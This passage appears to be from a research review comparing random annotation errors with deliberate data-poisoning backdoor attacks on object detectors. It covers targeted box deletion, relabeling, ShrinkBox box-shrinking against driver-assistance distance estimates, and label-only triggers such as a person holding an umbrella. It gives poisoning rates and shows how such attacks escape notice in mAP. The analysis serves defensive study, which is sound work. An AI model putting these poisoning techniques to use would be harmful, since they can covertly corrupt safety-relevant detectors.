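
To remove a share p of a group of m boxes, out of N in total, random deletion has to remove pN boxes, while the attacker removes only pm. Random deletion therefore needs N/m times as many deletions. This ratio depends only on how small the group is relative to the whole set, so it is the same at 60% as at any other share.

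| Target | Boxes in the target | Random deletions to remove 60% | Chosen deletions to remove 60% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in orange vests | 1,000 | 516,000 | 600 | 860 |
| A class with 10,000 boxes | 10,000 | 516,000 | 6,000 | 86 |
| A class with 250,000 boxes | 250,000 | 516,000 | 150,000 | 3.4 |
| Every object | 860,000 | 516,000 | 516,000 | 1 |

Concentrated errors also undermine defenses that assume wrong labels are in the minority. Chadwick and Newman explain that co-teaching works as long as the wrong labels don't form the dominant pattern. Only 0.07% of labels in the whole dataset are wrong, but 60% of the labels for people in vests are. If the detector gives a person in a vest a score of 0.4, the cross-entropy loss is 0.92 when that person still has a box and 0.51 when the box is missing. A method that drops the examples with the largest losses would therefore drop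 the correct labels in this group first. For classifiers, Jagielski and Severi prove that under some assumptions no defense against subpopulation attacks is possible.

### Why mAP barely changes

Suppose the "person" class has 250,000 training boxes, and the test set has the same proportions as the training set. The test set then contains about 10,700 people, 43 of them in orange vests. If the detector missed all 43, AP for "person" would fall by at most about 0.4 points. Averaged over 80 classes, that would lower mAP by at most about 0.005 points, a fortieth of the 0.2-point variation that Wang, Gao and colleagues found between repeated training runs.

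The real drop would probably be even smaller, because a person in a vest with a score of 0.4 still ranks above most of the background. Deleting 516,000 boxes at random would harm the detection of people in vests just as much, but would also lower COCO AP by around seven points, judging by the losses Niitani and colleagues measured at 50% and 70%.

Averaging also limits how much damage to one class can lower mAP. With K classes, reducing one class's AP from a to zero lowers mAP by a/K if the other classes don't change. Faster R-CNN has an average AP of 37.4 across COCO's 80 classes, so losing a typical class lowers its mAP by 0.47 points. Losing a class with a perfect AP of 100 would lower it by only 1.25 points. This maximum is 5 points with the 20 classes of Pascal VOC and 50 points with two classes.

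A table of per-class AP would make the failure of a whole class obvious, but not the failure on orange vests, because a 0.4-point drop for "person" looks like chance. Finding that failure would take a test set of people in vests.

### Where the argument is weak

The calculation assumes that nothing else in the dataset resembles the 1,000 people in vests, but people in orange coats or red jackets keep their boxes and raise the score. Suppose the network can't tell the people in vests from 4,000 others in bright clothes. After 600 deletions, 4,400 of these 5,000 people still have boxes, so the score is 0.88. Lowering it to 0.4 takes 3,000 deletions, and the ratio falls from 860 to 172. Random deletion doesn't have this problem, because the lookalikes lose their boxes at the same rate.

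The group must also have something in common that the network can recognize. If the attacker chose 1,000 people because they were photographed on a Tuesday, deleting 600 of their boxes would do no more harm than deleting 600 random boxes from the same class. One method in *Fragile Giants* looks for suitable groups by clustering the training data by a model's internal features. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines why some groups are easier to attack than others. Both deal with classifiers, so their results may not carry over to detectors. An attacker who can edit the images may not need a natural group, since a conspicuous trigger can supply the common feature.

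Detectors that train on only a sample of the background are harder to attack by deletion. If training uses every positive but only a quarter of the background, the people in vests still score 0.73 after 600 deletions. The attacker needs more than 800 deletions to push the score below 0.5. Random deletion would need more than 688,000, so the ratio of random to chosen deletions is still 860.

Choosing the errors helps much less when the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, because the errors have to reach most of the dataset. Judging by the earlier results, a more harmful kind of error may still reduce the number of boxes needed by a factor of about three. For example, the attacker could use consistently shrunken boxes instead of random jitter, or paired label flips instead of symmetric ones.

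An attacker can delete even fewer boxes by targeting rare classes, because mAP gives every class the same weight. Deleting all 6,000 boxes of three typical classes with 2,000 boxes each would lower COCO AP by about 1.4 points, while deleting 172,000 boxes at random lowers it by 1.3. This advantage shrinks as the attacker aims for more damage. Halving mAP this way means deleting every box of about 40 classes, or 430,000 boxes if the classes are of average size. An AP of zero for several classes would also be easy to notice.

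### What learning theory proves

Theorists have compared random and chosen errors since the 1980s. Their basic model is a learner that must find a yes-or-no rule from labeled examples.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, consider random errors that reverse each label independently with probability η. A rule that is wrong on a share d of the examples then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

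d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the labels at rate η. As long as η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, so the learner can find the correct rule by picking the one with the fewest disagreements. For example, if 30% of the labels are reversed, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule wrong on a tenth of the examples disagrees with 34%.

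The gap between the rules narrows as the noise rate η approaches one half, and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Raising the noise from 20% to 40% reduces the factor 1 − 2η from 0.6 to 0.2, which requires nine times as many examples. The proof also assumes that the learner chooses from a finite set of rules that includes the correct one. Angluin and Laird show that finding the best rule can take an impractical amount of computation.

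Chosen errors are far harder to tolerate. In Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, an adversary controls each example with probability η and can replace both the example and its label. To guarantee an error below ε on both the positive and the negative examples, a learner needs η to be less than

ε/(1 + ε).

For an error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%. It applies to any learning algorithm, however much data and computing time it has, provided that the learner must succeed on every distribution of examples and that the set of possible rules is "distinct". A distinct set contains two rules that both label some example positive and another negative, and each of the two also labels positive some example that the other labels negative.

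A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose sedans count as "cars", bicycles do not, and the only thing left to learn is whether vans or pickups also count. If vans do, the clean data might contain 90 sedans and 10 vans labeled "car", and 90 bicycles and 10 pickups labeled "not a car". The adversary adds 10 pickups labeled "car" and 10 vans labeled "not a car". If pickups count instead, vans and pickups swap places in both the clean data and the adversary's additions. The learner receives the same 220 examples in both cases, so it can do no better than chance at choosing between them. A wrong choice misclassifies 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives.

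The adversary controls only 20 of the 220 examples, or 9.1%, but all 20 are vans and pickups, so half of the 40 labels on vans and pickups are wrong. The limit of one half from the random case still matters, but it applies within the group under attack, as it does for the people in orange vests.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes a malicious adversary, who controls randomly selected examples, from a "nasty" one, who chooses which examples to control. Corrupted annotations most closely match a nasty adversary who can change only the labels. For that case, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives 2η as the lowest error that a learner with a fixed rule can guarantee, and proves that a learner whose predictions are partly random can reduce it to η.

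If 600 of 860,000 labels are wrong, 2η is 0.14%, or about 1,200 objects. The guarantee limits only the average error, so the learner could still be wrong about all 1,000 people in vests.

The guarantees are weaker still when the adversary targets a specific test example. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) prove that if some rule fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is proportional to dη. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. With d = 100 and 0.07% of the examples corrupted, dη is 7%, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality. If no rule fits the clean data perfectly, the extra error is of order √(dη), according to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025). In the same example, √(dη) is 26%, again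 leaving out the constant.

None of these limits transfers directly to a detector. The theorems count wrong yes-or-no answers on separate examples, but a single box changes the targets of many overlapping candidates, and AP measures how those candidates are ranked. Missing boxes turn objects into background but never the reverse, so they are not the two-way errors that Angluin and Laird study. Their result also requires finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels, which ordinary network training isn't guaranteed to do. Kearns and Li's limit describes the worst possible distribution of examples. It doesn't imply that corrupting 9.1% of COCO's boxes would produce a 10% error, or that a smaller attack would fail.

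### Errors with a pattern but no attacker

Some experiments fall between random and deliberate errors because they delete boxes in a pattern without aiming at a particular failure. In *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which pedestrians lose their boxes. They deleted 30% of the boxes in KAIST, a dataset of paired visible-light and thermal images, either at random or with a bias towards small pedestrians, whom human annotators are more likely to overlook. The detector was based on SSD and was scored by its miss rate, the percentage of pedestrians it misses, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detections per image.

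Koksal and colleagues deleted boxes from thermal videos of drones, either from frames picked independently or from 25 consecutive frames in every 100. They then set each YOLOv3 detector's confidence threshold to produce 2.4 false alarms per minute and compared hit rates, the percentage of drones found.

| Experiment | Score | All boxes | Random deletion | Patterned deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
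| KAIST, 30% deleted | Miss rate (lower is better) | 7.58 | 13.04 | 13.89 |
| Drones, 25% deleted | Hit rate (higher is better) | 97.5 | 97.2 | 90.8 |

On KAIST, errors biased towards small pedestrians raise the miss rate by 6.3 points, compared with 5.5 for random errors, so the bias adds only about 16% to the harm. Nearly all of the difference comes from daytime images, where the miss rate is 15.50% with the bias and 14.02% without it, compared with 10.88% and 10.74% at night. Each setting has only one score, so a gap this small could be partly chance.

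The deletion method may also have weakened the pattern. The published algorithm removes the smallest box in an image but never the last remaining one, so a small pedestrian who is alone in an image always keeps a box, and the detector still learns from many small pedestrians. The miss rate also covers pedestrians of all sizes, which would dilute any extra harm to the detection of small ones.

The drone experiment shows a much larger effect. Deleting a quarter of the boxes lowers the hit rate by 0.3 points when the frames are scattered and by 6.7 when they are consecutive. Koksal and colleagues explain that consecutive deletions leave some of the drone's poses out of the training examples entirely. Neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so scattered deletion still leaves boxes on about three-quarters of the views of each pose. Deleting half of the boxes in consecutive runs lowered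 the hit rate to 56.0, but the experiment did not include scattered deletion of half the boxes.

The thresholds support this explanation. If removing a quarter of the boxes at random only scales the scores down, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.375 should restore the original detections. Koksal and colleagues lowered it to 0.40 and recovered almost all of the lost hits. After consecutive deletions they lowered it to 0.38, but the detector still missed far more drones, so these deletions had changed the ranking as well as the scores.

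Koksal and colleagues also tried to make spurious boxes more harmful by giving them a pattern. They placed each box on a distinctive patch of background and tracked it through consecutive frames. At a rate of 25%, these boxes lowered the hit rate to 95.6, while randomly placed boxes lowered it further, to 94.1. The researchers had expected the opposite and concluded that their method had failed to create a pattern that the network could generalize. Each box followed its own patch of background, so the videos shared no appearance for the detector to learn. To be more harmful, repeated errors must therefore also resemble something in the test images.

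Ordinary annotation errors have patterns too, since annotators mostly miss small, partly hidden or tightly packed objects. Penquitt and colleagues report that methods for finding label errors worked well on synthetic noise in earlier tests but struggle to find real errors without raising many false alarms.

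## What published poisoning experiments show

Published attacks on detectors change from less than 1% to more than 20% of the training boxes, and most barely lower accuracy on ordinary images. Comparing these rates with random error rates requires caution because most attackers also paste a trigger into the photographs. The studies also define success differently, and some definitions overstate how well the attacks work.

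### Adding, relabeling and removing boxes

Chan, Dong and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 by editing the training boxes in three ways. They added a "person" box around the trigger, relabeled objects as people, or removed the boxes of people. Two of the attacks used relabeling, one with a trigger on each object and the other with a single trigger in the corner of the image.

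The poisoning rates in these experiments are fractions of images. The box counts below are based on the earlier estimate of 860,000 boxes in COCO, about 250,000 of them on people. The scores are for Faster R-CNN on COCO.

| Goal | Images poisoned | Estimated boxes changed | AP50 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a person appear | 10% | 12,000 added (1.4%) | 38.6 | 95% |
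| Turn each marked object into a person | 30% | 183,000 relabeled (21%) | 36.1 | 63% |
| Turn every object in the image into a person | 30% | 183,000 relabeled (21%) | 35.3 | 47% |
| Make marked people vanish | 20% | 50,000 removed (6%) | 36.9 | 80% |

The estimate for removed boxes assumes that the poisoned images contain an average number of people. If the attackers picked only images with people, the figure is higher. An object counts as vanished when the detector's confidence in it falls from above 0.5 to below 0.5.

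Accuracy on clean images falls as the number of changed boxes grows, much as it does with random errors. Chan, Dong and colleagues report a loss of under 10% in every case. But the attack that changes the fewest boxes succeeds most often. The 12,000 added boxes all surround the same pattern, so the detector learns it easily, as with the logos labeled as apples. Making the detector miss a person is harder because the trigger has to cancel out the person's own features.

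In another test on Pascal VOC, Chan, Dong and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images, or about 165, to try to make the detector miss sheep. The attack worked on 37% of sheep, compared with 67% of people at a poisoning rate of 20%. An unpoisoned detector lost 4.7% of the sheep when the trigger partly covered them. They attribute the weaker result to the small number of sheep in the dataset, which also limits how many an attacker can poison.

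Fine-tuning on clean images removed some backdoors but not others. After fine-tuning on clean Pascal VOC data, the poisoned Faster R-CNN still missed 63% of marked people but misclassified only 18% of marked objects as people.

### Why mAP is a poor measure of disappearance

When an attack targets a single class, mAP barely changes even if AP for that class falls sharply. In the COCO experiment above, the trigger cut Faster R-CNN's AP for people from 56.8 to 11.2, but its mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1. *ODPure* (2026), which proposes a defense against backdoors, reports a similarly small drop in mAP, from 72.0% to 71.6%, under a disappearance attack.

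When an attack targets every class, mAP can exaggerate the damage. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, put a white patch on 5% of COCO's objects and reduced their boxes to zero width and height. The poisoned Faster R-CNN scored 36.9 COCO AP on clean images, compared with 37.4 for a clean detector, but only 10.6 on images where every object carried the patch. The clean detector scored 35.2 on the same patched images, so the patch alone caused little of the drop.

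A score of 10.6 suggests that most of the objects vanished, but Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, repeated the attack and counted how many actually did:

| Detector | AP on triggered images | Objects that vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8 | 44% |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 29% |
| DINO | 0.2 | 98% |

Faster R-CNN and FCOS still found most of the objects, but they also produced duplicate detections and phantom boxes nearby, which Dunnett and colleagues attribute to the zero-size training boxes. Extra boxes like these can lower AP even when the detector finds every object. Suppose a detector finds both people in a test set but gives eight phantom boxes higher confidence. Precision is 1/9 at the first person and 2/10 at the second, so AP is 0.20.

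The two columns also come from different tests. AP is measured with a trigger on every object, while the count uses one triggered object at a time, so the extra triggers may account for some of the gap.

The usual success rate for relabeling attacks has a similar flaw, because it counts an attack as successful even when the detector still reports the correct class alongside the wrong one. When Dunnett and colleagues tested the relabeling attack from *BadDet* on COCO, its success rate was over 99% on all three detectors. But Faster R-CNN still detected the correct class for 45% of the objects, DINO for 58% and FCOS for 76%.

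Some studies also leave failed attacks out of their results. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps only poisoned detectors with a clean AP50 above 0.6 and a triggered AP50 below 0.05. This selection is reasonable for testing a defense, but the remaining detectors can't be used to estimate how often attacks fail.

### More poisoning, and still failures

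Dunnett and colleagues also tested a simpler disappearance attack that deletes the boxes of triggered objects. The table compares it with an attack that changes only the images and with their own method, BadDet+. Each cell gives the COCO AP on clean images, then the share of triggered objects that the detector missed.

| Detector (AP without attack) | Boxes deleted, images changed | Only images changed | BadDet+ |
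|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (39.2) | 37.3 / 35% | 35.5 / 55% | 38.0 / 97% |
| Faster R-CNN (37.0) | 36.6 / 40% | 35.1 / 62% | 36.1 / 98% |
| DINO (50.4) | 38.0 / 97% | 38.5 / 80% | 44.4 / 98% |

The number of deleted boxes is uncertain. Dunnett and colleagues used the default rates from earlier papers and list 25% for Luo and colleagues, but Luo and colleagues' own paper gives 5%. The rate applies only to objects large enough to carry the trigger, at least 40 pixels on the shorter side, so the attack deleted at most 43,000 boxes at 5%, or 215,000 at 25%.

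Raising the poisoning rate did not solve the problem. On a dataset of traffic signs, deleting more boxes made the detectors miss more signs but greatly reduced their accuracy on clean images, and no poisoning rate matched BadDet+ across the detectors. In the relabeling attack, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced duplicate detections at a rate of 100%. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that disappearance attacks can't work reliably through poisoned data alone.

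BadDet+ succeeds by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the detector recognizes a triggered object. The attacker must therefore control the training process, which a dishonest annotator does not. The attack's success rates of 97% to 98% are weak evidence of how much harm bad boxes can do by themselves.

The conclusion about poisoned data is too broad for DINO. On the traffic signs, with the trigger in a fixed position, deleting boxes made DINO miss 94% of signs and lowered its clean AP only from 59.3 to 56.3. BadDet+ made it miss 98% but lowered clean AP further, to 53.2. The same deletions made Faster R-CNN miss only 4% of signs. On photographs of real signs with physical triggers, deleting boxes made DINO miss 70% and Faster R-CNN under 1%.

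Under the label-frequency principle, nearly all triggered objects should vanish, since none has a box. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that the poisoned objects have little influence because they make up a tiny part of the background examples. The trigger's size may also matter. It is at most 24 pixels wide, so FCOS and Faster R-CNN may barely distinguish triggered objects from ordinary ones. If a detector can't tell them apart and 5% of all objects have lost their boxes, every object still scores about 0.95.

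DINO kept the highest score under every mixture of random errors, yet it is the easiest of these three detectors to backdoor by deleting boxes. A detector that learns rare patterns well may also learn the trigger well, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. But the backdoored DINO also lost 12.4 points on clean COCO images, about as much as from all four random errors at 20% each. This complicates the explanation because it suggests that DINO also learned to ignore objects without the trigger.

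### Separating the image from the box

*Attacking by Aligning* (2023) introduced an attack that changes only the images and leaves every annotation correct. It adds triggers to the background, where there are no boxes, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with background.

In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, this image-only attack made 32% to 38% of objects vanish with its original fixed-size trigger, and 55% to 80% when the trigger size varied during training. The second version beat box deletion on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, even though all its training boxes were correct. So when an attack changes both images and boxes, its success can't be attributed to the boxes alone. The comparison is inexact because the image-only attack adds several triggers to each poisoned image and the two attacks use different poisoning rates.

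A better-controlled test would train four detectors: one on clean data, one on data with only the triggers added, one on data with only the boxes deleted, and one on data with both changes. None of these studies reports all four. Luo and colleagues tested a detector trained on clean data on triggered images, but that only rules out that the patch itself hides the object.

The success of an attack that changes the images also depends on the trigger's position. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a DETR detector with a trigger in the top-left corner. The attack worked up to 87% of the time when the trigger kept its original place and size. When they tested triggers of 10 to 40 pixels at 144 positions, it worked about 4% of the time on average. Their own attack varies the trigger's position and size to avoid this weakness, but it still changes both images and labels.

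### An attack through labels alone

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) left the images untouched, so their experiment is the closest to the random-error studies. Their trigger is a natural arrangement of objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. They found 3,645 such pairs in 1,779 COCO images and either relabeled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's box. This poisoned 1.5% of images but only about 0.4% of all boxes.

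| | YOLOv3, relabeled | YOLOv3, deleted | YOLOv8, relabeled | YOLOv8, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO AP on clean images, before | 53.7 | 53.7 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| COCO AP on clean images, after | 53.2 | 53.5 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Success, steady arrangement | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Success, changing arrangement | 98.0% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 95.9% |

These results show that wrong boxes can plant a backdoor without any change to the images. Dunnett and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies only to the attacks they tested, which all used patches. A person under an umbrella is a much larger trigger than a 24-pixel square patch, and easier to recognize.

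The success rates are less general than they look because they are calculated over frames from nine videos, and neighboring frames are nearly identical. The three videos with changing arrangements show only two people and two umbrellas. The attack also activated on 0.5% to 3.9% of frames that did not meet the trigger conditions, and on 11% of such frames in the worst video.

Zhao and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates for the relabeling attack on one of the videos and found that the attack's success leveled off once more than 0.9% of images were poisoned. At the full rate of 1.5%, every matching pair has a wrong label, so 0.9% corresponds to about 60% of the matching images. If the other 40% kept their correct labels, the result fits the prediction that a detector learns a wrong label once it covers more than half of a group. But the experiment varied "the number of samples containing"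 the trigger, which could also mean that the other images were left out. In that case, the result shows how many examples the detector needs rather than what share of them must be wrong.

Either way, 0.9% of images contain about 2,200 of the pairs, equal to 0.25% of COCO's boxes. Random relabeling would have to change 236 times as many boxes to corrupt the same number of these pairs, by the same calculation as for the people in orange vests.

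### Boxes drawn too small

*ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on box size. Some driver-assistance systems estimate the distance to a car from the height of its box, so a box that is too small makes the car seem farther away. The attack put a patch on cars in KITTI and shrank their boxes to the size they would have if the cars were five meters farther away.

The poisoning rates are based on the 14,800 cars that met certain conditions, such as not being heavily hidden, rather than on all 35,450 training boxes.

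| Rate among eligible cars | Boxes changed | Share of all boxes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 148 | 0.4% | 31% (YOLOv10n), 87% (YOLOv10m) |
| 2% | 296 | 0.8% | 82% (YOLOv9t), 88% (YOLOv9s), 92% (YOLOv9m) |
| 4% | 592 | 1.7% | 96% (YOLOv9m) |
| 50% | 7,400 | 21% | 97% (YOLOv9m) |

The letters after the version numbers indicate size, from n and t (the smallest) to m (the largest tested). Larger detectors are easier to attack at low poisoning rates, which Shahzad and colleagues attribute to such models' greater capacity to learn varied associations. Almost all of the gain in attack success is reached by a poisoning rate of 4%.

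The averaging argument for jitter explains why so few boxes are enough. If an annotator shrank 592 random boxes among KITTI's roughly 26,000 cars, the median edge position would hardly move. But if those 592 cars are the only ones with the patch, every patched car in the training set has a box that is too small, so the median edge position for patched cars moves inward.

A prediction counts as a success here if its box is closer in height to the shrunken box than to the correct one. The success rate covers only predictions that overlap the shrunken box with an IoU of at least 0.6, so it leaves out cars the detector missed or located badly. Error in the distance estimates is a more practical measure, and for patched cars the average rose from about 1.7 to 5.5 meters with a poisoned detector.

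The attack is also hard to see in mAP. In one example, it reduced a box's area by 34%, which leaves an IoU of 0.66 with the original if the smaller box lies inside the larger one. A prediction that matched the smaller box would still count as correct at AP50, even when scored against the original box, because AP50 requires an IoU of only 0.5.

### Label-only attacks on image classifiers

Researchers have studied label-only backdoors more thoroughly in image classifiers. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, which selects labels to change so that training on clean images imitates training on images with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels (2%) made the attack succeed 99.4% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 90.7%. With 500 changed labels, the attack succeeded 87% of the time. With a fainter trigger that altered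 only three pixels, it succeeded 21% of the time with 1,000 changed labels.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports successful attacks at poisoning rates as low as 0.1%. The rate is a share of the images outside the target class, so 0.1% would be 45 labels on CIFAR-10. At 0.5%, or 225 labels, the attack worked 97.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

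These rates may not carry over to detectors. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, and FLIP's main trigger is a faint wave pattern that also covers the whole image. A detector makes thousands of predictions per image, and the trigger has to affect those for the target object. An attack that makes a detector miss an object has no direct counterpart in a classifier that must always choose a class. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military object detection, argues that attacks on classifiers don't transfer directly to detectors, because a detector has to locate objects as well as classify them.

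The results are also weaker on harder classification tasks. Xu and colleagues tested FLIP on six datasets and found that reaching a success rate above 50% often reduced clean accuracy by more than eight points. They also found it sensitive to the victim's network design, although Jha and colleagues report 98% success when they designed 1,500 label changes for one network and used them on a related one.

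Multi-label classifiers, which list all the classes in an image without locating them, are closer to detectors. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked them by changing only the labels of images that contain a particular combination of objects, similar to the person and umbrella example. When Xu and colleagues tested this attack on Pascal VOC, it worked 85% to 88% of the time but lowered AP for the attacked class to about 74. An attack developed by Xu's group kept that AP at 93 but worked only 68% to 70% of the time.

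### Attack rates beside noise rates

The next table compares the detector attacks with random errors of the same kind. The "random loss" column estimates how many points of COCO AP Faster R-CNN would lose if the same share of boxes had random errors, based on measurements by Ryoo and colleagues. These estimates are only a rough guide for other detectors and for KITTI.

| Attack | Reported rate | Share of all boxes | Clean mAP, before and after | Random loss | Attack success |
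|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, Dong and colleagues: boxes added, Faster R-CNN | 10% of images | 1.4% | under 10% lower | 0.1 | 95% |
| Chan, Dong and colleagues: boxes removed, Faster R-CNN | 20% of images | 6% | under 10% lower | 0.4 | 80% |
| Luo and colleagues: boxes reduced to zero size, Faster R-CNN | 5% of objects | 5% | 37.4, 36.9 | 0.3 | measured only by mAP |
| Dunnett and colleagues: one object per image relabeled, Faster R-CNN | 30% of images | 4% | 37.0, 35.0 | 0.7 | 99%, but 45% keep the correct class too |
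| Dunnett and colleagues: boxes removed, Faster R-CNN | 5% or 25% of eligible objects | up to 5% or 25% | 37.0, 36.6 | up to 0.3 or 1.6 | 40% |
| Zhao and colleagues: labels changed, YOLOv3 | 1.5% of images | 0.4% | 53.7, 53.2 | 0.1 | 98% to 99.7% |
| Shahzad and colleagues: boxes shrunk, YOLOv9m | 4% of eligible cars | 1.7% | 65.8, plotted only | 0.1 | 96% |

The attack by Luo and colleagues allows the closest comparison, because their clean Faster R-CNN has the same AP and AP50 as Ryoo and colleagues'. Deleting 5% of the boxes at random lowered AP by 0.3 points, and the attack on 5% of the objects lowered it by 0.5. The 0.2-point difference is small enough to be chance. The chosen errors therefore did about as much damage as random ones on ordinary images, but far more on triggered images.

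Relabeling is easier to notice. It lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 2.0 points, compared with about 0.7 for the same share of random flips. All the wrong labels name the same class, which may make them more harmful, as with paired flips, but the triggers in the training images may also contribute to the drop.

The random baseline for added boxes is uncertain. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) found spurious boxes more harmful than missing ones on COCO, while Ryoo and colleagues found the reverse. But a loss several times larger than the table's 0.1 points would still be small compared with a 95% success rate.

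No published study appears to have compared the effects of equal numbers of random and deliberately chosen box errors on the same detector. In the nearest experiment, which used classifiers, Jha and colleagues changed the labels of 150 to 1,500 images, chosen either by FLIP or at random. With equal numbers of changed labels, random selection produced a much weaker backdoor, and it needed about ten times as many to work. The random changes all relabeled one class as one target class, so random errors spread over every class would probably need to be much more numerous.
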